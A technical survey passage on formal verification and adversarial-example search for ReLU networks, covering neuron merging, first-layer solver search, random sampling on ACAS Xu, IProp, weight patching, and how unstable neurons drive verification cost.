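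Interval arithmetic gives the same bound of −0.2, because when the copies can move separately in every layer, each upper bound combines positive weights with upper bounds and negative weights with lower bounds, as interval arithmetic does. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, use this construction for implicit networks, which replace the stack of layers with an equation. They describe it as the natural extension of interval bounds to such networks.

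A function f is mixed-monotone if it has a two-argument version d(x, x′) that never falls as x rises, never rises as x′ rises, and equals f(x) when x′ = x. On a box with lower corner p and upper corner q, f lies between d(p, q) and d(q, p). The choice of d determines how tight these bounds are. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) illustrate this in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, whose true range is 0 to 1. Writing f as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2, while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives −1 and 1.

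They prove that no other difference of two never-decreasing functions gives a narrower range here. The function rises by 1 and then falls by 1, and the range must be at least as wide as the sum of these movements. They then train networks built as such differences, with a penalty on the width, and bring the width to within 0.5% of this limit. On deep networks, the resulting ranges are only 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN and take far less time to compute. However, the method requires a special architecture, so it doesn't help test ordinary networks that are already trained.

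### Merging neurons with the same label

Elboher and colleagues designed the labels to build a relaxation. They merge neurons with the same label to get a smaller network whose margin is never higher than the original's, so a proof that the smaller network is safe also holds for the original.

To merge two increase neurons in the same layer, the program gives the new neuron the larger of their two weights from each neuron in the previous layer, and the larger bias. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones. If the incoming values are never negative, the new neuron's value is at least as high as both old values, so merging has the same effect as raising both neurons, which can't raise the margin. For decrease neurons, the program uses the smaller incoming weights and bias instead.

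ReLU outputs and ordinary pixel values are never negative, but other inputs may be. An input x between −1 and 1, for example, has to be replaced by x + 1, and each first-layer neuron's bias reduced by its weight on x.

The original method first splits each neuron so that the outgoing weights of each copy have a single sign, then splits the copies again by increase and decrease, which produces up to four copies of each neuron. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) show in *Abstraction and Refinement* that the increase and decrease labels are enough, because only the combination of a weight's sign and the label of the neuron it leads to matters. The network therefore at most doubles in size.

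Liu and colleagues also remove single neurons by what they call freezing. This replaces an increase neuron with its upper bound or a decrease neuron with its lower bound, and adds the resulting constant to the next layer's biases. In the reduced example network, h2 has a decrease label and a lower bound of 0. Freezing it has the same effect as pruning its connection to b2, which can create false adversarial examples but can't hide a real one. Pruning h1's connection did hide a real one, because it fixed an increase neuron at its lowest value instead of its highest.

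### Refinement after a false counterexample

As with Ladner and Althoff's merging, a counterexample in the merged network may not be one in the original network. If it is not, the program splits some of the merged neurons again and restarts the verifier. In the worst case, this repeats until the program has restored the original network.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher et al., 2022) gives an example in which merging neurons only wastes time. A network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, and an output above 800 counts as a violation. The true outputs run from 680 to 714. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x), which runs from 1,400 to 1,470, so every input appears to be a violation, and the only possible refinement restores the original network.

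The order of the merges also affects the resulting weights. Suppose one increase neuron has weights of 1 and 3 to two increase neurons in the next layer, and another has weights of 3 and 1. If the program merges the pair in the next layer first, the weight between the two merged neurons is 3 + 3 = 6. If it merges the pair in the earlier layer first, the weight is 4, the larger of 1 + 3 and 3 + 1. Undoing merges in the wrong order can produce a network that is no longer valid for proofs, so Liu and colleagues' program, NARv, records which steps depend on which.

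### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, with Marabou as the verifier. On 90 problems with a limit of 20 hours each, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without. On the problems it solved both ways, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. However, the networks that settled these problems were larger on average than the originals, with 385 neurons compared with 310, counting inputs and outputs.

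The results were different for 900 problems that are closer to a search for adversarial examples because they involve small changes to the inputs. Merging reduced the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026, but Marabou solved fewer problems with it (805) than without it (893). Elboher and colleagues had picked inputs where the best advice was far ahead of the second best, so they expected most of these problems to be safe. A very coarse network can prove an easy case almost at once, but a hard case may need many rounds of refinement.

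Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 900 problems for each of four box sizes and a one-hour limit. They ran two versions of the original method. One merges as many neurons as possible, and the other stops as soon as a sample input appears to be a violation. The table gives the number of problems solved and the average number of hidden neurons in the network on which they were solved.

| Largest change per input | NARv | Original method, stopping early | Original method, full merging |
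|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 (271 neurons) | 892 (860) | 884 (828) |
| 0.02 | 881 (210) | 815 (882) | 731 (824) |
| 0.03 | 893 (212) | 497 (887) | 368 (784) |
| 0.04 | 886 (229) | 327 (884) | 233 (684) |

The original method took between 12.6 and 27.6 times as long as NARv on average. Its final networks were more than twice the size of the unsplit ones, so refinement had undone much of the merging. Liu and colleagues blame the four-way split for much of this.

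NARv also helped on larger networks, though not on easy problems. On a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons, Marabou averaged 60 seconds alone and 100 seconds with NARv for the smallest box. For the largest box, it solved 7 of 25 problems alone and 20 with NARv, with a limit of ten hours per problem. Liu and colleagues got similar gains with another constraint-based verifier, but did not test neuron merging with verifiers based on fast bounds, such as CROWN.

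### Later changes to the method

Cohen and colleagues try to avoid false counterexamples by raising the threshold for a violation. In their example, the merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so merging adds at least 686 for every input. They can therefore raise the threshold from 800 to 1,486, which the merged network's output never reaches.

However, the bound of 714 already proves that the original output stays below 800, and the bound on the original output proves safety whenever this adjustment helps. Let c be the old threshold, u the upper bound on the original output and l the lower bound on the merged output. The new threshold is c + l − u. If u is greater than c, the new threshold is below l, so every input in the box still counts as a violation and the adjustment doesn't help. If u is at most c, the original network is already proven safe and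 merging is unnecessary.

The reported gains therefore probably come from bounding the original network. Cohen and colleagues solved 2,674 problems on ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, while the original method solved 1,618. On ACAS Xu, their method solved 397 problems with interval bounds, the same number as the original method, and 851 with tighter bounds.

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reuses results from one round of refinement in the next. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with a merged increase neuron on. After that neuron is split, its two parts cannot both be on in a counterexample, provided that the search has made matching decisions about the other neurons. (In fact neither part can be on, because the merged neuron's pre-activation is at least as high as either of theirs.) On 1,080 ACAS Xu problems,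 reusing results reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the number of search states by 21.5%. The extra bookkeeping took nearly a tenth of the running time.

Some newer methods simplify networks without using these labels. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) removes connections and any neurons this cuts off from the output. This should remove very few neurons from fully connected networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons with similar bounds on the given box.

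Labels also don't show how much a neuron matters. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures this with the coefficients from back-substitution, which show how strongly each neuron affects the bound on the output. Unlike gradients, these coefficients can be non-zero even when the neuron is off.

The coefficients can suggest, but not prove, a direction for a mixed input. In the reduced example network, the bound used earlier for clipping, g ≥ 0.25 − 0.375(x1 + x2), suggests raising both inputs, which leads to (1, 1). If the lower line for h2 has slope 1 instead of 0, the bound becomes g ≥ 0.25 + 0.375·x1 − 1.125·x2. The coefficient of x2, the increase input, is negative in both bounds, but the coefficient of x1 changes from negative to positive.

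## Searching for an adversarial example from the first layer alone

If every input has an increase or decrease label, one run of the network finds the lowest margin. Mixed inputs are harder because nothing shows which way to move them. Chauhan and colleagues choose values for the mixed inputs by solving an optimisation problem that contains only the inputs and the first hidden layer, then check the result on the full network. The problem stays small however deep the network is. But it does not contain the margin, so the solver has to maximise a substitute, and how well the search works depends on how closely the substitute matches the margin.

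### The search step by step

1. The program labels the neurons from the output back to the inputs. It splits mixed hidden neurons into two copies but leaves mixed inputs whole.
2. It sets each increase input to its upper limit and each decrease input to its lower limit.
3. It writes the pre-activations of the first hidden layer as linear functions of the inputs. It then asks Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, for values of the mixed inputs that maximise the sum of the increase neurons minus the sum of the decrease neurons.
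4. It runs the resulting input through the whole network. If the network misclassifies it, the search ends.
5. Otherwise, it adds a soft constraint for each first-layer neuron, meaning a preference that the solver may break. An increase neuron should be at least as high as it was at the failed input, and a decrease neuron at most as high. The program also forbids the failed input itself and returns to step 3.

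After 80 failed attempts, the program returns "unknown", which does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Any adversarial example it reports is real, because step 4 uses the original network.

Chauhan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has four inputs, two output classes and one hidden layer of four neurons. The original input is (0.6, −1.9, −0.7, −1), and each value may move by up to 0.5. The score is 4.6 for the correct class and −0.25 for the other. The third input has an increase label and the fourth a decrease label, so they move by the full 0.5 to −0.2 and −1.5. The first two are mixed, and Z3 sets them to 0.1 and −1.4. The scores are then 1.1 and 1, so the classification is still correct. On the second attempt, Z3 changes the first input to 0.85. The scores become 1.1 and 1.75, so the new input is an adversarial example.

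The first attempt does not need a solver. The objective is linear and the mixed inputs can move independently, so each one goes to one end of its range. A program can find which end by adding up the input's weights to the increase neurons and subtracting its weights to the decrease neurons. If the result is positive, the input goes to its upper limit, and if negative, to its lower limit. This resembles the single step of the fast gradient sign method, except that it counts every first-layer neuron as +1 or −1 instead of using the neuron's actual effect on the margin.

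### How well the objective matches the margin

In the reduced example network, h1 is labeled increase and h2 is labeled decrease. Input x2 is also labeled increase, so step 2 sets it to 1. Then a1 = x1 + 1 and a2 = x1 − 1, so the objective a1 − a2 equals 2 for every x1. The solver may therefore return (−1, 1), where the margin is 1.5 and the attempt fails.

The soft constraints do not help here. After a failed attempt with x1 = c, one constraint is x1 ≥ c and the other is x1 ≤ c. Every other value of x1 violates exactly one of them, so they do not steer the solver towards any particular value. The network misclassifies only inputs with x1 above 0.5, which is a quarter of the range.

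The objective fails because it uses the values before the ReLU is applied. With x2 at 1, a2 is never positive, so h2 stays at 0 however much x1 increases. If the solver maximises h1 − h2 instead, the objective is x1 + 1, which is highest at x1 = 1. The solver then finds (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5, on the first attempt.

The same flaw explains why the first attempt failed in Chauhan and colleagues' example. At that input, the two increase neurons have pre-activations of 3.1 and −0.3, and the two decrease neurons have 2.1 and −2.6. The two neurons with negative pre-activations are off, so they don't affect the scores, but they still count in the objective. For the two neurons that are on, the difference is 3.1 − 2.1 = 1. Raising the first input from 0.1 to 0.85 increases this difference to 1.75, because the input has a weight of 2 to the increase neuron and 1 to the decrease neuron. The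 solver still set the first input to its lowest possible value, so the neurons that were off must have cancelled or outweighed this gain.

Including the ReLUs would make the problem somewhat harder. A decrease neuron would need no binary variable, since the objective already pushes its output down, but each unstable increase neuron would need one. A first layer of 50 neurons would therefore need at most 50 binary variables.

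Counting every neuron equally causes a separate problem. Suppose a change in the input raises an increase neuron by 1 and a decrease neuron by 0.5. The objective rises by 0.5, so the change counts as an improvement. But if the decrease neuron affects the margin three times as strongly as the increase neuron, the margin also rises by 0.5, which makes misclassification less likely.

The objective even depends on details that don't change what the network computes, such as the rescaling that Plate and colleagues used. If we multiply the incoming weights of a2 in the reduced example by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the objective becomes 11 − 9·x1, and the solver picks (−1, 1), which fails. If we use 0.1 instead of 10, the labels are the same, but the objective becomes 1.1 + 0.9·x1, and the solver picks (1, 1), which succeeds.

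Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge they do not know a good objective. The labels do not show which of two increase neurons matters more, or whether raising an increase neuron is worth more than lowering a decrease neuron. For future work, they suggest combining the labels with a measure of each neuron's importance. The coefficients from back-substitution would be one candidate.

### Split neurons cancel out

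Mixed neurons in the first hidden layer contribute nothing to the objective, because the two copies of a split neuron always have the same value. The increase copy adds this value to the objective and the decrease copy subtracts it.

In the original example network, before the program deletes b1, the neuron h1 is mixed. Its copies cancel, which leaves a3 − a2 = 2·x2 + 3. Maximising this sets x2 to 1 but again leaves x1 undetermined. h1 matters most, because no input is adversarial unless it is on, but the cancellation removes it from the expression being maximised.

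If every first-layer neuron is mixed, the objective is zero everywhere, and the solver can return any point in the box. The soft constraints don't favor any direction either, because one copy of each split neuron should be at least as high as before and the other at most as high. Any change in the neuron's value satisfies one of these constraints and breaks the other.

This may be the usual case in large dense networks, where nearly every neuron outside the last hidden layer is mixed if the signs of the weights are random. Chauhan and colleagues tested networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, but they do not report how many neurons or inputs were mixed. Elboher and colleagues say that their four-way split increases the number of hidden neurons in the same networks from 300 to 1,200, which is four copies of each. If 1,200 is the actual count rather than an upper limit, every hidden neuron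 was mixed.

In that case, the search on these networks only tried up to 80 points that Z3 happened to return. The algorithm labels the network without first computing bounds. Computing them might have helped, because deleting neurons that are always off can turn mixed neurons into labelled ones.

### Moving the query to later layers

Chauhan and colleagues also describe how to make the search complete. The query can include the second hidden layer and maximise the same kind of sum there, then the third, and so on up to the output. In the reduced example network, a query on the second layer maximises b2 and finds (1, 1) immediately.

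Queries on later layers are harder because they have to include the ReLUs of all the layers before them. With six hidden layers of 50 neurons, a query on the first layer has no ReLUs, one on the second has 50, and one on the output has 300. The output query contains the whole network, and Chauhan and colleagues say it is essentially no better than existing complete methods. They therefore propose a fixed number of attempts at each layer before moving to the next, so the program solves the larger queries only if the smaller ones fail.

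At the output, the objective also needs to change if there are several rival classes. Suppose the solver maximizes the sum of the rivals' scores minus the correct class's score, and the correct class scores 3 at two different inputs. If two rivals score 2.9 each at the first input, the objective is 2.8. If they score 3.5 and 0 at the second, it is only 0.5. The solver therefore picks the first input, which the network classifies correctly, over the second, which is adversarial. Running a separate query for each rival avoids this.

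Chauhan and colleagues implemented only the first-layer version. They have not determined when a program should move to a later layer, or tested whether querying the second or third layer would find more adversarial examples than spending the same time on the first.

### Results on ACAS Xu

The experiments use ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. The system chooses one of its 45 networks according to the current sensor readings. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and five outputs, which score the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

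Researchers test these networks against ten properties. Each property is a condition that the scores must meet for every input in a certain region. Property 2, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Properties 3 and 4 require that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead at close range. The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

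A violation of one of these properties is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because there is no original input and the regions can be large. In properties 1 and 2, for example, the two angles can take any value.

Chauhan and colleagues compared their search with the versions of α,β-CROWN and Marabou that entered the 2021 verification competition. They allowed 116 seconds per problem and ran all three programs on a single processor core, although α,β-CROWN is designed to use a GPU. Each table entry gives the number of violations found and the total time.

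| Property | Problems | First-layer search | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 (84 s) | 0 (64 s) | 0 (649 s) |
| 2 | 45 | 34 (30 s) | 38 (426 s) | 35 (1,489 s) |
| 3 | 45 | 3 (83 s) | 3 (93 s) | 3 (306 s) |
| 4 | 45 | 3 (83 s) | 3 (12 s) | 3 (95 s) |
| 5 to 10 | 6 | 0 (12 s) | 0 (578 s) | 0 (527 s) |
| All | 186 | 40 (292 s) | 44 (1,173 s) | 41 (3,067 s) |

Chauhan and colleagues conclude from the total times that their tool is about 75% faster than α,β-CROWN and 90% faster than Marabou. This is misleading, because the programs did different amounts of work. The first-layer search returned "unknown" on 146 problems, after about 1.9 seconds each, and these account for 283 of its 292 seconds. On such problems, the two verifiers went on to try to prove that no violation exists. A single timeout adds 116 seconds, so most of the 578 seconds that α,β-CROWN took on properties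 5 to 10 probably came from timeouts.

The totals are a poor measure of speed, as property 4 shows. α,β-CROWN took only 12 seconds for all 45 problems, so it can't have timed out on any of them and presumably resolved them all. The first-layer search took seven times as long and left 42 unresolved.

A fairer comparison uses only the 40 problems where the first-layer search found a violation. On these, the first-layer search took 9.2 seconds in total, α,β-CROWN 13.9 seconds and Marabou 799.7 seconds. The advantage over α,β-CROWN shrinks from a factor of four to 1.5, or about 0.12 seconds per problem, while the advantage over Marabou grows from a factor of 10 to 87. This comparison still favours the first-layer search because it leaves out every problem on which that search failed.

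Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all of the same 186 problems under the same time limit. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47, so the first-layer search missed seven violations. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the verifier nnenum had already settled all 186 problems by the time Chauhan and colleagues published their results.

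### Random points do about as well

Chauhan and colleagues did not compare their search with PGD or with random points. Even testing the corners of the box would have been a useful baseline. A box with five inputs has only 32 corners, so a program can try them all in fewer than half of the 80 attempts allowed in the first-layer search.

In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, Das, Mohalik and colleagues (2021) had already used random points to search for violations on ACAS Xu, without labels or gradients. Their program picks an output score to push up or down, depending on the property, and draws 150 random points from the allowed region. If none is a violation, it keeps the points with the best scores, narrows the region to exclude the others, and draws a new batch. It repeats this until it finds a violation or 60 seconds have passed.

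They ran this program 100 times on each problem and listed 43 violations that it found in at least 96 of the runs. The average times for 38 of them add up to about 3 seconds. For 25 of the 43, the program needed fewer than 150 points on average, so it usually finished within the first batch, which is purely random.

On the networks that violate properties 3 and 4, the first random point was a violation in every run. These six cases are among the 40 violations that the first-layer search found, but they are too easy to measure the quality of a search method. Violations of property 2 are sometimes almost as easy to find. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that at least 2.35% of the region violates it on one network. At that rate, a program should need at most about 43 random points on average, and Das, Mohalik and colleagues needed 36.

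A rough comparison gives no sign that the labels and the solver improved on random sampling. Chauhan and colleagues' 40 violations were 34 of property 2 and three each of properties 3 and 4. For the 34 violations of property 2 that random sampling found fastest, and all six of the other two properties, its average times add up to 10.1 seconds. The first-layer search took 9.2 seconds, but on a processor with more than twice the clock speed. The 34 networks may not be exactly the same in both sets of results.

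Das, Mohalik and colleagues also report that sampling found one violation each of properties 7 and 8, where neither the first-layer search nor the two 2021 verifiers found any. But some problems are hard for sampling too. For property 2 on one network, it needed about 70,000 points and 19 seconds on average.

Random points are much less useful on images. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) compared several search methods on ACAS Xu networks and on classifiers of handwritten digits. Random search found violations on ACAS Xu, but the paper reports that it failed in most cases on the digit classifiers. An adversarial image usually requires hundreds of small changes that all push the margin the same way, while random changes largely cancel out. Success on ACAS Xu therefore does not show that a search would work on images, and Chauhan and colleagues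 leave images, video and audio to future work.

### Passing targets back through the layers

Another way to search one layer at a time is to start at the output and work backward to find what each layer should produce. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) introduces such a method, IProp, for networks whose weights are all −1 or +1 and whose hidden neurons output only −1 or +1. A small change in the input of such a network usually doesn't change its output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks have to replace the neurons' step function with a smoother one, and the resulting network can behave very differently from the real one.

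IProp first finds the ideal output of every neuron in the last hidden layer. This is +1 if the neuron has a larger weight to the rival class than to the original class, and −1 if it has a smaller one. IProp then solves a small MILP to find outputs of the preceding layer that produce as many of these targets as possible. It repeats this step back to the input, using each solution as the target for the next MILP. The final MILP is used to find a suitable change to the input within the perturbation box. IProp runs the result through the whole network and keeps it only if the margin has improved.

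The ideal outputs of the last hidden layer correspond to increase and decrease labels. In earlier layers, IProp does not need to classify neurons as mixed. When a neuron helps some targets and hinders others, the solver weighs these effects against each other and still gives the neuron a definite value.

IProp moves toward the ideal outputs in small steps, because the small perturbation box usually makes it impossible to reach them all at once. In each round, it targets the neurons in the last hidden layer that already have their ideal output, plus a few randomly chosen ones that do not. The number of added neurons starts at 5% of the layer and halves after every five rounds without improvement. When several solutions reach equally many targets, IProp chooses the one closest to the network's current state, which is more likely to be achievable in the earlier layers.

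Khalil and colleagues tested IProp on 100 images each of handwritten digits and clothing, using networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons. Solving a MILP of the whole network soon became too slow as the networks grew. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, it took an average of 27 seconds for two layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds for two layers of 200. The MILPs for single layers took only a few seconds each.

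On the smallest networks and boxes, IProp fooled the network almost as often as the full MILP did. It also beat a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method on nearly all the networks. The gradient attack hardly improved after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second gradient attack could raise its success rate considerably. These results may not carry over to ReLU networks, where gradient attacks can use the true gradient.

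IProp makes better use of failed attempts than the first-layer search does, because it builds on a new input only if the margin has improved. Chauhan and colleagues' program also runs each input through the full network, but checks only whether the network misclassifies it. The program then takes its next soft constraints from the latest failed input, even if an earlier one had a better margin.

### Changing the weights first

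Madhukar, one of Chauhan's co-authors, later worked on a different method that also ends with a problem on the first layer. In *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2023) first look for a small change in the network's weights that causes the misclassification, then convert it into a change in the input.

The conversion is easy only for weights in the first layer, but finding a change there directly would require a solver to handle the whole network. Khan and colleagues therefore start with a middle layer. They find a change to its weights that makes the network predict the rival class, and record the values that the layer's neurons now produce. These values become targets for the first half of the network, with its original weights. They then repeat the procedure on the middle layer of that half, and keep halving until they reach the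 first layer.

In the paper's small example, the input is (0.5, 0.5), and the network has two hidden layers of two neurons each. The correct class scores −5 and the rival scores −6.5. Changing the middle weights makes the second hidden layer produce 1/4 and 1/8, which gives scores of −0.5 and −0.375, so the rival now scores higher. With the original middle weights restored, the second hidden layer still produces 1/4 and 1/8 if the first produces 1/8 and 0, which can be achieved by changing the first-layer weights.

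The last step is to find an input that produces 1/8 and 0 with the original first-layer weights. Solving the linear equations i1 + i2 = 1/8 and −i1 + 2·i2 = 0 gives the input (1/12, 1/24). Both values moved by less than the limit of 0.5, and the unmodified network now classifies this input as the rival class.

The equations do not always have a solution within the box. A layer with more neurons than inputs gives more equations than unknowns, and even when a solution exists, it may require too large a change. The ReLU loosens the requirements somewhat, because a neuron that should output 0 only needs a pre-activation of at most 0. Khan and colleagues also use this freedom to change as few pixels as possible.

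They tested the method on handwritten digits, small colour images and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They report that their adversarial images look more natural than those of earlier methods and change fewer pixels, and by smaller amounts.

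## How the gains change as networks grow

Khan and colleagues' attack can run on ImageNet classifiers because it solves only small problems and may stop without an answer. An exact search has to account for the whole network, so it often fails as networks get larger. The total number of neurons is a worse predictor of when it will fail than the number that remain unstable after preprocessing.

### Unstable neurons and solving time

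Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in each network they tested. The table gives averages per image for eight combinations of network and box size, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The time includes computing the bounds.

| Classifier | Training | Largest change | ReLUs | Unstable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
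| Digits, fully connected | certified | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |
| Digits, convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Digits, convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Digits, larger convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Digits, larger convolutional | certified | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 98.8 s |
| Colour images, convolutional | certified | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22.4 s |
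| Colour images, residual | certified | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 s |

The two classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs differ only in how they were trained. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the network's error over the whole perturbation box, which pushes the weights towards values that give tight bounds. Adversarial training minimises the error on inputs that PGD finds, which does not directly encourage tight bounds. The adversarially trained classifier has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes 39 times as long.

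A small number of hard images cause most of this difference. For both classifiers, the solver decides at least half of the images without branching. But for the adversarially trained classifier, it needs at least 3,529 branches on 5% of images, which raises the average to 750, compared with 1.9 for the other classifier.

The adversarially trained classifier is slower to verify but more accurate, misclassifying 0.96% of unchanged test images compared with 1.89% for the certified classifier. With changes of up to 0.1, the certified classifier fails on exactly 4.38% of images. Tjeng and colleagues could only show that the adversarially trained classifier fails on between 4.21% and 7.21%, because the solver ran out of time on the remaining images. The adversarially trained classifier may therefore be the more robust of the two.

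Across the 11 combinations that Tjeng and colleagues tested, average time has a rank correlation of 0.67 with the number of unstable neurons, but only 0.25 with the total number of neurons. (A value of 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly.) Eleven cases, several of which share an architecture, are too few to make the exact values very reliable.

The residual network shows why size matters so little. Only 1.8% of its 107,496 ReLUs are unstable, while 89% are always on and 9% always off, so the network is close to linear on each box. The bounds also eliminate about seven of the nine rival classes. The solver decides most images without branching and reaches the 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of them. However, the network misclassifies 73% of the unaltered test images, so robustness is only relevant for the other 27%.

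The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the running time. The residual network has 3.5 times as many as the adversarially trained digit classifier, yet takes about a ninth of the time. The solver needs to branch only when the relaxation is too loose to decide the question, and a thousand unstable neurons with narrow ranges may loosen it less than a hundred with wide ranges. The number of remaining rival classes also matters. The slowest network in the table has 500 neurons, and the bounds eliminate none of its rival classes.

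### Larger boxes

We can calculate exactly when a first-layer neuron becomes unstable. Let z₀ be its pre-activation at the original input and S the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If no pixel reaches the limit of its valid range, the pre-activation can move by up to ε·S in either direction, so the neuron is unstable when ε·S exceeds |z₀|. In the example network, the neuron a1 = x1 + x2 has S = 2. Its pre-activation at the input (0.6, 0.6) is 1.2, so it becomes unstable when ε exceeds 0.6.

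Enlarging the box never narrows a neuron's true range. Das and colleagues point out that a neuron that changes sign on a small box therefore also changes sign on any larger box around it. Enlarging the box can thus only add to the neurons that really need a binary variable.

The number of unstable neurons can rise suddenly as the box grows. Tjeng and colleagues varied the box size for the certified classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, which was trained with changes of up to 0.1, and found a sharp rise just above 0.102. Two other networks showed no such jump. Certified training seems to have pushed many neurons just far enough from zero to stay stable on the box used in training.

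One can train for a larger box instead. Tjeng and colleagues trained the same architecture for changes of up to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the networks had an average of 116, 151 and 173 unstable neurons, respectively. Verification took between 5 and 7.3 seconds per image. But the error on unchanged images rose from 1.89% for the original classifier to 4.23%, 11.40% and 26.13%. In the last network, 91% of the neurons are always on, so it can compute little that is nonlinear near an image.

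### Greater depth and width

Bounds get looser with depth because errors from each layer carry into the next. At a pre-activation of zero, a ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation allows values up to −u·l/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the pre-activation. This limit is 0.5 for a range of −1 to 1, and 1 for a range of −2 to 2. The next layer multiplies these errors by its weights and adds them up, which widens its pre-activation ranges. More of its neurons then appear unstable, and each of those introduces a larger error. Das and colleagues describe the same compounding, which often leaves the final bounds too loose to prove anything.

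Width has a different effect. Suppose a neuron has n inputs and random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n, a common scale at the start of training. This scale keeps the typical pre-activation about the same size as n grows. But if each input can change by up to ε, the pre-activation can move by up to εS, where S is the sum of the absolute weights, and S grows in proportion to √n. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the pre-activation can move by about 2.2 in either direction, while its usual size is below 1, so nearly every first-layer neuron would be unstable. Training changes the weights, so this estimate applies only to untrained networks, but it shows the instability that robust training has to overcome.

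Ladner and colleagues report results for three pairs of convolutional classifiers with certified training, each pair consisting of a network and a wider version of it. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Largest change | Timeouts, normal width | Timeouts, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour images, 10 classes | 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
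| Small colour images, 10 classes | 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

On the first set, the verifier proved 66.04% of images safe for the normal network and 60.28% for the wide one. If every image that timed out were safe, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wide network would be more robust. A designer who chose between them on proven robustness might therefore pick the less robust one. In the second row, width made no difference. The two networks there were trained for a box four times as large. This training lowered accuracy on unchanged images from about 84% to about 57%, and it may have left few unstable neurons at either width.

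### The cost of preprocessing

The preprocessing methods scale very differently. In a fully connected network with n inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, ignoring the output layer, a labelling pass processes each weight about once, so it takes about L·n² steps. The number of steps for interval arithmetic grows at the same rate.

In a network with L layers of n neurons each, back-substitution carries the expressions for each layer's neurons back through every earlier layer. Each step multiplies two n-by-n matrices, so the total is about n³·L(L − 1)/2 multiplications. Linear programming requires solving up to two programs for every neuron after the first layer, and the programs are larger for neurons in deeper layers.

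| Network | Labelling, weights visited | Back-substitution, multiplications | Linear programs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 50 | 15,000 | 1.9 million | 500 |
| 12 layers of 50 | 30,000 | 8.3 million | 1,100 |
| 6 layers of 100 | 60,000 | 15 million | 1,000 |

A GPU can do 15 million multiplications in far less than a second, so back-substitution remains practical on much larger networks than these. The bottleneck is the linear programs. Solving two for every ReLU in the residual network would mean nearly 215,000 per image, and no solver could finish those in the 15 seconds that Tjeng and colleagues report. Progressive tightening made that time possible, because interval arithmetic must have settled almost every neuron before any linear program ran.

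When a network has many unstable neurons, the program solves more linear programs while computing bounds and then has more cases to search. The labelling pass avoids the extra linear programs, but in dense networks it leaves nearly every neuron mixed.

### Training for stability

If unstable neurons make verification slow, one remedy is to train networks that have fewer of them. Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding a term for this to the training loss. Two of them then tried it with other co-authors, in a paper by Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For each neuron with bounds l and u, they add

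−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the loss, multiplied by a constant that sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. The product l·u is negative exactly when the bounds have opposite signs. A neuron that ranges from 1 to 2 contributes −tanh(3), or about −1, and one that ranges from −1 to 2 contributes −tanh(−1), or about 0.76. Training lowers the loss, so it moves neurons away from zero.

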